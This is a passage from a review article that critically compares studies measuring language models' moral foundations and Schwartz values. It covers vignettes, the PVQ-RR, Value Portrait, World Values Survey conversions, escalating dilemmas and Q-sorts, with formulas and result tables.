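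Inferring a model's politics from its moral profile also assumes that the link between the two in people holds for models. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) notes a lack of systematic research on whether particular moral priorities cause political leanings in models. The steering results suggest that they can, at least when researchers change the activations directly.

Even if the link holds, the only distinctively liberal parts of Kirgis's pattern are the harsh ratings for care and the mild ones for loyalty, authority and sanctity. One of the fairness vignettes describes a student copying a classmate's exam answers. In the revised theory, this is closer to a breach of proportionality than of equality, and American conservatives score higher than liberals on proportionality. Aksoy's models were high on proportionality and low on equality, which is not a typical liberal combination.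 The high liberty ratings are ambiguous too, because libertarians scored highest on liberty in the study by Iyer and colleagues.

Training to avoid harm could explain the care ratings. Developers teach models to refuse cruel or degrading requests, and a model that has learned to object to cruelty would severely judge a boy who laughs at an amputee. This would also fit the unexpected correlation between care and sanctity, since a company that is strict about cruel content may be strict about sexual content as well. But this explanation predicts harsh ratings for sanctity violations, and on average the models rated those more mildly than Americans did. The idea that models judge acts only by the harm they do fits better. A man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it hurts nobody directly, and neither does someone who keeps an old phone. If this is right, the models resemble liberals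 because they judge every act by its harm, rather than because they favour a political side.

Kirgis compared the models with the average American, so a negative gap for authority means they scored below a mixture of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The gap doesn't show that they match liberals. Testing that would require separate averages for each group. Kirgis also acknowledges that a single human sample is a weak basis for conclusions about alignment.

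A sample from another country might not change the result much. On a common scale from 0 to 30, the Norwegian averages that Andersen and Dichas used are all within 1.4 points of the American moderates' averages in the original questionnaire's scoring sheet. Gemma 4 differed clearly from the Norwegians only on care and fairness, so that comparison reproduces only part of Kirgis's pattern. But the same models would look more permissive if compared with people from countries with stronger binding concerns, and a sample with weaker ones could remove the gap. Collecting answers to the vignettes from several countries would show how much the label "liberal" depends on comparing the models with Americans.

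None of this explains why loyalty stands out. Among Americans, political views predict loyalty, authority and sanctity scores about equally well, so a liberal slant should lower all three by similar amounts. Kirgis hypothesizes that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train into their models. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal because he is open about it. Training for honesty could also explain the harsh ratings of fairness violations, since cheating in an exam is deceptive. It doesn't explain as well the ratings of a girl who takes her father's car after curfew, but the gap there was smaller.

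Kirgis did not test this hypothesis, but the existing vignettes would allow a first check. Some describe people who reveal something unflattering about their own group, while others, such as the one about a man who leaves his family's business for a competitor, do not. If honesty training is responsible, models should be much more lenient than people about the disclosures and roughly as strict as people about the rest. If they are equally lenient about both, they probably give loyalty itself less weight than people do.

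## What Schwartz surveys show about language models

Schwartz's questionnaires cover much that moral foundations tests leave out, such as ambition, pleasure and safety. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values for Mental Health Integration*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to four chatbots and compared their answers with people's. The chatbots gave more importance to universalism and self-direction than people did, and less to achievement, power and security. A therapy client who cares most about a secure job might not share those priorities.

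That comparison treats each chatbot as one respondent with one set of values. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* instead examined whether a model can produce a population of respondents, each with values that fit together the way a person's do.

### Six models and five prompts

The six models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. The researchers gave each model the PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. In three others, the researchers told the model to answer as a particular person, identified by a name, demographic details or a short biography.

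The fifth method, value anchoring, ends the prompt with "Answer as a person that is" and a description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity. The descriptions come from a different Schwartz questionnaire, so the prompt doesn't repeat the portraits used to measure the value.

Many combinations of model and prompt produced value rankings that correlated above .8 with the human ranking. GPT-4's ranking with the basic prompt was the clearest exception, with almost no relation to the human one. Gemini Pro's ranking also correlated only about .49 with the human one when it answered as named people at a temperature of 0.7. It ranked humility second and benevolence–caring 13th, whereas with the same names at temperature 0 it had ranked benevolence–caring third.

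The value circle was harder to reproduce. For each model and prompt, the researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs and turned the correlations into a map. They then rotated and shifted the map to match the human one as closely as possible and calculated

misfit = sum over the 19 values of (distance between the model's position and the human position)²

The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.7, where a lower figure means a closer match.

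| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic details | Biography | Value anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .88 | .28 | .74 | .22 | .22 |
| Gemini Pro | .69 | .57 | .75 | .28 | .11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .57 | .57 | .47 | .58 | .16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .44 | .44 | .22 | .40 | .10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .82 | .12 | .16 | .32 | .11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .64 | .19 | .15 | .25 | .17 |

If the researchers also scaled both maps to the same size, as is usual, two unrelated maps of 19 points would have a misfit of about .9, so GPT-4's result with the basic prompt would be close to chance. Value anchoring gave a low misfit for every model, although biographies did equally well for GPT-4 and demographic details did slightly better for the larger Gemma model.

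The researchers conclude from the results with the basic prompt that language models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. With that prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or rated portraits of the same value inconsistently. Only the inconsistent answers are evidence against coherence. A person with firm values who took the questionnaire 300 times would also fail to produce the circle, because the small differences between their runs would be noise. A fairer test of a single respondent is whether values on opposite sides of the circle get opposite priorities within one run, as Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found in individual adults.

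### Why value anchoring produces the circle

The researchers lined up the results so that the anchored value was always at position zero, then averaged them. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored almost as high, and values on the far side of the circle scored lowest. A sine wave fitted this pattern well for every model except the smaller Gemma.

A wave like this is enough to create the whole circle. Suppose that when the prompt anchors value i, the model's score for value j is

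score = m(j) + a cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where m(j) is the model's usual score for value j, a is the strength of the anchoring, and θ is a value's angle on the circle. If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between values j and k across the runs is

r = cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

This is close to 1 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposite values. It does not depend on the usual scores m(j), so a model can reproduce the circle perfectly with any ranking of values, including one that puts power first.

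The model must have learned how one value bears on the others. A prompt about protecting nature gives no instructions about wealth, yet a model that follows the wave gives a low rating to the person who wants to be rich. The researchers don't know whether models learn this in pretraining or later. They note that people who hold conflicting values tend to become more consistent over time, while a text can present both sides of a dilemma without resolving it. Models could also have learned Schwartz's circle from the many publications that describe it.

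### One profile or many?

These results show that one model can play many people with different and fairly coherent values, so a single profile from a single prompt is a poor description of everything the model can express. But the roles also share a baseline, the usual scores m(j). If the anchors are evenly spaced, their effects cancel out in the average over all runs and leave m(j). The table compares these averages, at temperature 0, with the human averages from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study.

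| Value (centred score) | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–tolerance | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.93 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| Security–societal | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.49 | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.04 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
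| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.37 | 0.32 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Power–dominance | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.14 | −2.12 | −1.86 | −1.72 | −2.30 |

All six models gave more weight to tolerance than people do, and less to pleasure and dominance. This agrees with Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' findings on universalism and power. Their findings on achievement and security hold for only some of these models.

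Five of the six models score at least 0.4 points below people on dominance. Rankings alone would not show this gap, because dominance comes last for people and last or second to last for every model.

Averaging may explain some of the gap. People disagree about what matters, so their preferences partly cancel out and their averages are closer to zero than most individuals' scores. If a model's runs resemble one another, averaging them preserves its strong preferences. The list of anchors may also favour universalism, since it includes three descriptions of that value and a separate one for animal welfare.

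### ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek

Even if models lean in a common direction, the country where a company trains its model might make a difference. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. Segerer expected DeepSeek, as a Chinese model, to score higher on self-transcendence and lower on self-enhancement than the two American models.

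The analysis used ordinal regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a higher rating. Those odds were about 3.5 times as high for portraits of self-transcendence as for portraits of openness. The first prediction failed, because DeepSeek did not rate self-transcendence especially highly. The second prediction held. DeepSeek tended to give lower ratings in general, and its odds of a higher rating were a further 88% lower for self-enhancement. That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 9% to more than 99%.

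Segerer sees the result as consistent with a collectivist culture, but the explanations that the models gave with their ratings suggest something else. In response to a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, DeepSeek wrote, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress, but it added that its developers and users judge its performance, and it chose "a little like me". The two models describe their own ambitions in much the same way, but their ratings differ because they compare a chatbot with a person in different ways.

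This would also explain why DeepSeek's openness ratings were well below the other models', since the openness portraits describe people who want fun and excitement. Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek's low scores may come from a decision about how a chatbot should present itself. The cultural explanation has little support elsewhere, since Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek's answers to Hofstede's questions were closer to American scores than to Chinese ones.

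### Realistic replies instead of portraits

A model can judge a piece of advice more easily than it can judge a person's ambitions. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the portraits with replies that a chatbot might write. Its 104 questions came from conversations with chatbots, a Reddit forum on personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, 520 in all.

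To learn which values the replies express, the team recruited 681 people, about 46 for each reply, who rated how similar the reply was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-portrait version of the PVQ. If people who identified with a reply tended to score high on conformity, the reply became a conformity item. In one example, a student asks whether to stay friends with someone who uses drugs, and the reply suggests involving an adult they both trust. Agreement with this reply correlated .53 with conformity scores.

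Other links are less intuitive. One reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. Agreement with it correlated .49 with achievement and −.34 with benevolence.

The team chose this method because labels based on what a text seems to express were often wrong. They took 20 items from each of two older datasets and had 40 people respond to each item. People's answers clearly correlated with the labeled value for only one item from the first dataset and two from the second. When the team told GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a particular value, only 9 of 80 correlated with that value. With so few raters, these checks would miss many weak correlations, but they are a reason to be wary of labels that nobody has compared with people's measured values.

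The new items have a similar weakness. The team kept a link between a reply and a value if their correlation was statistically significant and either above .3 or below -.3. With 46 raters, an unrelated reply and value have about a 4% chance of passing this test. The team tested 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations passed, but about 220 would have passed by chance even if no reply were related to any value.

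Han and colleagues point out that when a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, those values are usually close together on the circle. But chance correlations would show the same pattern, because if the raters who happened to like a reply score high on benevolence, they will probably score high on universalism too. Testing the chosen replies on new people would be a better check.

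The benchmark scores a model by averaging its ratings of the replies for each value and then centring the averages. Across 44 models tested in early 2025, benevolence, security and self-direction generally scored highest, and tradition, power and achievement lowest. Small models often had almost flat profiles. Llama 3.1 8B's scores ranged only from −0.05 to 0.18, while the 405B version's ranged from −0.55 to 0.84. A flat profile may mean that the model gives similar ratings whatever the reply says.

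The high security scores don't contradict Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, who found that chatbots scored low on security compared with people, not compared with the chatbots' other values. The participants' ratings of the replies could serve as a human baseline to check whether security is also low on this test.

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer as people from different groups. Its left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, whereas the real difference among 37,498 Europeans was 0.03. Its male personas scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than its female ones, but in the European data women scored slightly higher than men. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so their sizes are hard to compare, but there is no obvious reason a different test would reverse a sex difference.

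Telling GPT-4o to hold a particular value was also less precise than value anchoring was on the PVQ-RR. When the team steered it towards benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. The team infers that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But its benevolence score may have had little room to rise because it was already high, or some of the benevolence items may have been included by chance. On the PVQ-RR, the portraits and anchors describe values in similar words, which may make the right answers easier to guess.

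### Reasoning models

Han and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored higher on benevolence than comparable models that don't.

| Models compared | Benevolence, without and with reasoning | Universalism, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard and thinking modes | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.32, 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.40, 0.43 |
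| DeepSeek's chat model and R1 | 0.51, 0.78 | 0.25, 0.50 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini scored 0.72 and 0.82 on benevolence, while the company's six other models in the study averaged 0.49. But one version of GPT-4o scored 0.79 without reasoning, and o1-mini scored no higher than the others on universalism.

The researchers speculate that each step of reasoning reinforces an ethical leaning. Claude provides the most useful test of this because the same model was surveyed with and without thinking. Thinking raised Claude's benevolence, but also raised security by 0.24 and self-direction by 0.31, and lowered hedonism by 0.19. Reasoning may therefore strengthen many of the preferences a model already has, just as larger models have more pronounced profiles than small ones. Tradition doesn't fit this explanation, because it was Claude's lowest value and thinking brought it closer to zero.

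### 106 models and the World Values Survey

The largest study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, from September 2026, compares 106 models with about 95,000 people who took the World Values Survey. Each model answered 242 of the survey's questions, and each question was asked with 625 different invented backgrounds, for about 150,000 queries per model. The backgrounds varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank.

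To turn the answers into Schwartz scores, the researchers gave each question a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each of the ten values. The score for value k is

v(k) = sum over questions of w(q, k) × (expected answer to question q)

where w is the weight. For example, one question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. "Very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, and so on down to 0. A model with an 80% chance of the first answer and a 20% chance of the second has an expected answer of 0.93. The question has a weight of +1 for stimulation and for conformity, so the model gains 0.93 towards both.

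That choice of values is odd, since the obvious match for friendship is benevolence. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the questions by majority vote, and all five chose stimulation and conformity for the question about friends. The researchers treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training can make the same mistake. The labels are also based on what a text seems to express, and Han and colleagues found that such labels rarely matched people's measured values.

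### Why stimulation comes first

On this test, nine of the 12 proprietary models in the main results scored highest on stimulation, often followed by self-direction or hedonism. On the PVQ-RR with value anchoring, all six models scored below their own average on stimulation, and five did on hedonism.

| Test | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR with value anchoring | Universalism, benevolence, self-direction | Power, tradition |
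| PVQ-40 | Universalism and benevolence | Power and achievement, most clearly for DeepSeek |
| Value Portrait | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Tradition, power, achievement |
| World Values Survey questions, converted | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | Not reported |

The studies tested different models, but the human results show that the conversion itself is a large part of the problem. After conversion, the three highest values for people worldwide are universalism, power and conformity, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found power at the bottom in nearly every country. Because the method moves power from last place to second among people, we can't use it to learn which values models rank highest. If people took both the World Values Survey and a PVQ, researchers could see which of the 242 questions correlate with each value and choose the weights accordingly.

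The effect of reasoning also looks different on this test. Asking models to think step by step raised their scores for hedonism and achievement most, though only by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Benevolence was not among the main gains. The result may differ because these were ordinary models prompted to reason rather than models trained to do so, but the change of test may also matter.

### Do models share a narrow set of values?

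The study's main claim is that models form tight clusters outside the human range rather than reflecting the diversity of human values. It measures how far each model is from the human average across all ten values. The average distance is 0.53 for people, compared with 0.98 for the proprietary models and 0.75 for the open ones in the main results. Most models are also further from their closest country than any two countries are from each other.

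A wrong choice of weights wouldn't necessarily produce this gap, because the same weights apply to people and models. A habit of picking high or low answers could. The squared distance has two parts:

distance² = 10 × (average gap over the ten values)² + (distance after centring)²

If a model has exactly the human priorities but scores 0.31 higher on all ten values, its distance from the human scores is √10 × 0.31 = 0.98, which is the average for the proprietary models. Meyer and colleagues found that biases of this kind accounted for most of the differences between models on a personality test.

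The study sorts people into five types, one of which, almost a quarter of the human sample, scores low on all ten values. Some of these people may simply avoid strong answers. Centring everyone's scores would show how much of the gap between people and models reflects different priorities.

The comparison has two further problems. The models answered against backgrounds designed to put pressure on their values, while people answered as themselves. The published formulas also use a signed sum for models but a plain average for people. The released code should show whether both sets of scores are on the same scale.

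By the study's own figures, "outside the human range" is too strong for some models. About a tenth of people belong to a type whose centre is 0.69 from the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.61) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.64) are closer to the average than that, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.51) is much further away.

The claim that the clusters are tight compares the spread of one model's repeated answers with the spread of answers from thousands of different people in a country. One person answering 625 times would probably form a tight cluster too. To test whether models differ less from one another than people do, we need to look at the variation between models. Their distances from the human average range from 0.41 to 1.51, so the 106 models can't all share one position. The study's maps make the clusters look more separate than these figures do, but they reduce ten dimensions to two with a method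 that mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the gaps between clusters are hard to interpret.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Models tend to rank concern for others high and power low on the PVQ-RR, the PVQ-40 and Value Portrait, which use different items and formats. People do the same, so the agreement partly reflects the common human ranking. But on the PVQ-RR, models score lower on dominance and higher on tolerance than people usually do. Those scores are centred, which removes any constant tendency to give high ratings but not a tendency to choose admirable answers. Training that rewards considerate and tolerant replies could produce this pattern in every company's models.

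The values that models share by default are not very firmly fixed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* describes models as having a rigid core of values, but it also tested how easily prompts could shift each of the ten values in two small models from the Llama and Qwen families. On a separate set of test material, a prompt alone shifted 17 of the 20 scores by about as much as national populations differ from each other. Tradition was the only value that resisted prompting in both models.

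## Where the two frameworks disagree about the same models

Studies of moral foundations mostly tested different models from studies of Schwartz's values, so their results are hard to compare. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is an exception. Oliver and colleagues gave it the vignettes, and Han and colleagues gave it Value Portrait. Two other studies tested it under both frameworks. *MOSAIC* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026) gave it the MFQ-2 and the SVS, along with seven other questionnaires and four games. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) had it choose between two actions in thousands of dilemmas, with each action labelled under both frameworks.

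| Test | Framework | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes (Oliver and colleagues) | Moral foundations | Care, fairness | Loyalty, authority, sanctity |
| MFQ-2 (Coppolillo and Ferrara) | Moral foundations | Care, loyalty, proportionality | Equality |
| Dilemmas (Wu and colleagues) | Moral foundations | Care, fairness | Loyalty, liberty |
| SVS (Coppolillo and Ferrara) | Schwartz | Universalism | Not reported in words |
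| Value Portrait (Han and colleagues) | Schwartz | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Tradition, power, achievement |
| Dilemmas (Wu and colleagues) | Schwartz | Universalism, benevolence | Hedonism, power |

For the dilemmas and Value Portrait, the table gives the typical order across all the models in the study. The prompts also differed. Coppolillo and Ferrara asked for only a number and ran each questionnaire five times at a temperature of 0.6, while Wu and colleagues asked for only an A or B.

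Concern for others is at or near the top in every row, and deference to groups is low in most of them. The clear exception is loyalty, which is high on the MFQ-2 but low on the vignettes and in the dilemmas. All three results come from Moral Foundations Theory, so the choice of framework can't explain the difference. A respondent can endorse loyalty in general and still be slow to condemn a disloyal act, or give it up when something else is at stake.

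Equality looks more like a contradiction between the frameworks. Gemini scored much lower on the MFQ-2's equality foundation than the other two models in the study, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, yet it ranked universalism, which includes equality, first on the SVS. But the SVS defines equality as equal opportunity, while an MFQ-2 item is about everyone making the same amount of money, and many people want equal opportunity without wanting equal incomes.

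Coppolillo and Ferrara also report that embeddedness, a preference for tradition and the norms of one's group, was the highest of the three models' "cultural values". That would contradict the low weight of tradition elsewhere, but Schwartz uses the cultural values to compare countries, so a single model's score has the same problem as a score on Hofstede's dimensions.

Sometimes only one framework covers a subject. In the dilemmas, models chose universalism over power 93% of the time, and none of the moral foundations covers that preference. Conversely, the models Coppolillo and Ferrara tested got almost the highest possible scores on a separate questionnaire about rewarding people by merit, which has no counterpart in the SVS. Those results fit the models' high proportionality scores.

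### How scoring alone can create a disagreement

Researchers usually report raw scores for moral foundations and centred scores for Schwartz's values. If a model agrees strongly with everything, this difference in scoring is enough to produce contradictory findings. The table shows scores for an invented model and an invented sample of people, with foundations on the MFQ-2's scale from 1 to 5 and value groups on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6.

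| Foundation or value group | People, raw | Model, raw | People, centred | Model, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.9 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Equality | 2.9 | 4.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Proportionality | 3.9 | 4.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Loyalty | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Authority | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Purity | 3.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.9 | 5.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Openness to change | 4.4 | 5.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
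| Conservation | 4.4 | 5.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.5 | 5.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

A paper on moral foundations would use the raw scores and conclude that the model gives more weight to harm than people do (4.9 against 4.2) and is much stricter about purity. A paper on Schwartz's values would use the centred scores and conclude that the model gives less weight to other people's welfare than people do (+0.2 against +0.6). The papers would contradict each other about concern for others, although the model had the same answering habit on both tests. The contradiction disappears if both use the same kind of score.

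A model that picks low numbers throughout would look indifferent to morality on the MFQ-2 and have the same flat profile on the PVQ. Meyer and colleagues found models with biases in both directions on personality and risk tests. They also found that a model's bias was more stable within one kind of test than between kinds, so a researcher can't safely measure it on a personality test and subtract it from an MFQ score. They suggest, but have not tested, reversing the answer scale for half of a test's items. A habit of picking high numbers would then raise half of the ratings and lower the other half. This could be an easy way to improve the MFQ and PVQ.

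### Two questionnaires, three models

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert et al., 2024), an early study that used both frameworks, gave language models tests of values, moral norms and personality, among others. The models were older text encoders, which represent a passage as numbers and are mostly used to classify text, not to write replies. They leaned towards conservative moral norms. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because text encoders lack the later training that shapes a chatbot's answers.

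Coppolillo and Ferrara tested whether scores on the two frameworks are related in models as they are in people. In people, tradition correlates positively with loyalty, and security with authority, but in the three models both correlations were strongly negative. Egalitarianism on the SVS also correlated negatively with equality on the MFQ-2. They conclude that Moral Foundations Theory alone is not enough to evaluate a model's ethics, because models may have no coherent set of values behind their answers to different tests.

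Three models are too few to support this. Each model gave nearly the same answers in all five runs, so each correlation is effectively based on three data points. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the chance that three data points give a correlation stronger than c in either direction is

P(|r| > c) = 1 − (2/π) arcsin(c)

For c = .9, 29% of unrelated pairs of scores would appear very strongly related, half of them negatively. Coppolillo and Ferrara argue that the small variation between runs rules out noise as the explanation. But such small variation also means that the repeats add almost nothing to what we can learn from three models.

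Even if the negative correlations held up in a larger sample, they wouldn't show which questionnaire was inaccurate. The better reason to use other questionnaires alongside the MFQ-2 is that it has no items about ambition, power or pleasure.

### Dilemmas that escalate

Wu and colleagues applied both frameworks to the same choices, which avoids differences between questionnaires. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 five-step dilemmas, and the researchers kept 3,302. In one, someone short of money finds a wallet full of cash in a park. Later, another person claims the wallet and threatens violence, and finally a police officer demands it. At each step, nine models chose between two actions. From the second step on, the prompt included the earlier steps and the model's own choices.

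Three models labelled each action with the foundation it expressed best and, separately, with the Schwartz value it expressed best. The majority label counted, and people settled the few cases in which all three labels differed. The researchers then calculated

preference = (times chosen / times offered) − 0.5

A model that always chose care when it was available would score +0.5 on care, and one that never did would score −0.5.

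Under Moral Foundations Theory, the usual order was care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 for every model at every step. Fairness tended to rise as the dilemmas escalated (from +0.03 to +0.18 for Gemini), while loyalty fell (from −0.23 to −0.31 for one GLM model from China). Under Schwartz's theory, universalism rose (from +0.27 to +0.34 for Claude 3.5 Haiku), while benevolence fell (from +0.23 to +0.14 for the same GLM model).

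The two sets of labels therefore lead to different conclusions about whether concern for others held steady. A shift in concern from friends to strangers can leave the care score unchanged, but it shows up in Schwartz's framework, which treats the two kinds of concern as separate values. The study concludes that care decreased, but its results show that it didn't. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the mistaken conclusion.

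Sanctity ranks surprisingly high, given that the models in Kirgis's study judged sanctity violations mildly. The high rank may come from the labelling instructions, which defined sanctity so broadly that almost any stand on principle could count. The definition included "moral boundaries", and the example was a dinner guest who politely declines to eat quickly when the host insists.

Wu and colleagues also report that the models' preferences were not transitive, meaning that they did not fit a single order, but their main example does not show this. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness 52%, which all fit the order care, sanctity, fairness. The last figure is lower than the other two would suggest, but it does not reverse the order.

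Some of the results for Schwartz's values are real cycles. Claude chose tradition over conformity 73% of the time, conformity over stimulation 83% and stimulation over tradition 75%. These percentages may come from very few dilemmas, though. All six models in the table chose tradition over conformity either 64% or 73% of the time, which is what 7 or 8 out of 11 dilemmas would give. Each pair of values also appeared in different stories, so a model might choose tradition in a story about a funeral but not in one about a dress code, without being inconsistent.

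Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack stable moral principles and generate preferences by imitating statistical patterns that suit the context. Their results better support the weaker claim that one ranking of values can't predict a model's choice in every dilemma. The same may be true of people, but the study has no human baseline.

### One choice, two conflicts

Suppose Grace, an accountant at a charity, discovers that a friend at work has been claiming false expenses. She asks a chatbot whether to report him or keep quiet.

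| Framework | Reporting him | Keeping quiet | The conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Theory | Fairness, because he is cheating | Loyalty, because he belongs to her team | An individualizing foundation against a binding one |
| Schwartz's values | Universalism, because the people the charity helps lose money | Benevolence, because he is a friend who relies on her | Two neighbouring self-transcendence values |

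Suppose the chatbot recommends reporting the colleague in nine of ten such cases. With Wu and colleagues' formula, it scores +0.4 on fairness and −0.4 on loyalty, or +0.4 on universalism and −0.4 on benevolence. From the same ten answers, one researcher could report that the chatbot puts individuals before groups, and another could report that it gives little weight to benevolence, the value that people in most countries rank first.

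Other labels are just as defensible. Reporting the colleague also follows the charity's rules, so it could be labelled authority or conformity. If he is Grace's manager, reporting him defies authority instead. If she fears losing her job, keeping quiet serves her personal security, and in Schwartz's terms the conflict is between her own interests and other people's. Moral Foundations Theory has no label for this self-interest. A labeller who has to choose a foundation might still pick loyalty, and the chatbot's advice to report him despite the risk would then count as disloyalty.

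Neither framework has a separate score for honesty. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Yuan and colleagues (2024) in which models chose truth over loyalty in 93.48% of dilemmas. The SVS counts both "honest" and "loyal" towards benevolence, so this preference could cancel out within a single score. Kirgis suggests that honesty training explains why models are lenient about disloyalty, but neither framework can show this directly.

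### Ranking 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of respondents agreeing with everything by having people and models rank the same statements, a method called a Q-sort. Each of the 140 moral statements has one main label from Schwartz's 19 values and one or more labels from Moral Foundations Theory. Three of the statements are relevant to Grace's dilemma.

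| Statement, shortened | Main Schwartz value | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Group loyalty doesn't excuse serious wrongs to outsiders | Universalism–concern | Fairness, loyalty |
| Relatives shouldn't cover up each other's serious crimes | Conformity–rules | Fairness, loyalty, authority |
| Don't leak information that could endanger your team | Security–societal | Loyalty, authority |

The first two statements are labeled loyalty even though they set limits on it. The foundation labels indicate a statement's topic, so someone who ranks all the loyalty statements highly isn't necessarily especially loyal.

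Thirty-five people sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, by how much priority each deserved as a general moral principle. The columns had 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 places. Twelve models instead ranked all the statements, and a program put the top eight in the +4 column, the next 12 in the +3 column, and so on. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, which made 240 sorts.

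The fixed columns give every sort a mean of zero and the same spread. Even a respondent who agrees with everything or avoids extreme ratings has to fill the end columns, with eight statements at the bottom. The drawback is that 56 statements had to go below zero, where the labels ran from "slightly unimportant" to "extremely unacceptable", even though most people would accept nearly all of the statements.

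A factor analysis grouped the people by how similarly they had sorted the statements and found three viewpoints. The researchers named them Empathic Protection (the best match for 22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). The names don't fit well, since the Civic Decency group put freedom to choose one's partner, career and beliefs in the top column, while the Liberty & Accountability group put a statement against tight government control of information in the bottom column. Leaving out any one participant generally changed the viewpoints little. But the participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old, so they are a narrow human baseline.

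### The two similarity measures and their results

Both similarity measures compare maps of the 140 statements. On the human map, a statement's three coordinates are its positions in the three viewpoints. For a model, a principal component analysis of its ten sorts provides the coordinates. Procrustes similarity (φ) rotates the human map to fit the model's map as closely as possible and then correlates the coordinates. The other measure (ρ) takes the distance between every pair of statements, which gives

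140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 distances

on each map, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets. A perfect match scores 1 on both measures. Unrelated maps average about 0 on ρ but about .1 on φ, because the rotation always finds some resemblance.

The table gives two figures each for φ and ρ, the first at a temperature of 0 and the second at 0.7. Consistency is the average correlation between a model's sorts at a temperature of 0.

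| Family | Model | Consistency | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | .60 | .37 / .23 | .18 / .15 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | .86 | .14 / .20 | −.04 / .07 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | .79 | .17 / .12 | .05 / .02 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | .76 | .05 / .05 | −.01 / .06 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | .07 / .04 | −.03 / .03 |
| Gemini | 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | None / .12 | None / .03 |
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo | .55 | .28 / .34 | .03 / .11 |
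| GPT | 5.1 | .47 | .37 / .37 | .11 / .14 |
| GPT | 5.2 | .73 | .19 / .16 | .03 / .01 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B and 32B | 1.00 | None | None |
| Qwen | Qwen3-Max | .80 | .24 / .14 | .12 / .02 |

A DeepSeek model and a GPT model scored highest, and the Gemini models generally did worst, but no model came close to the human map. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo on both measures. "None" means that the ten sorts were too similar to produce a three-dimensional map.

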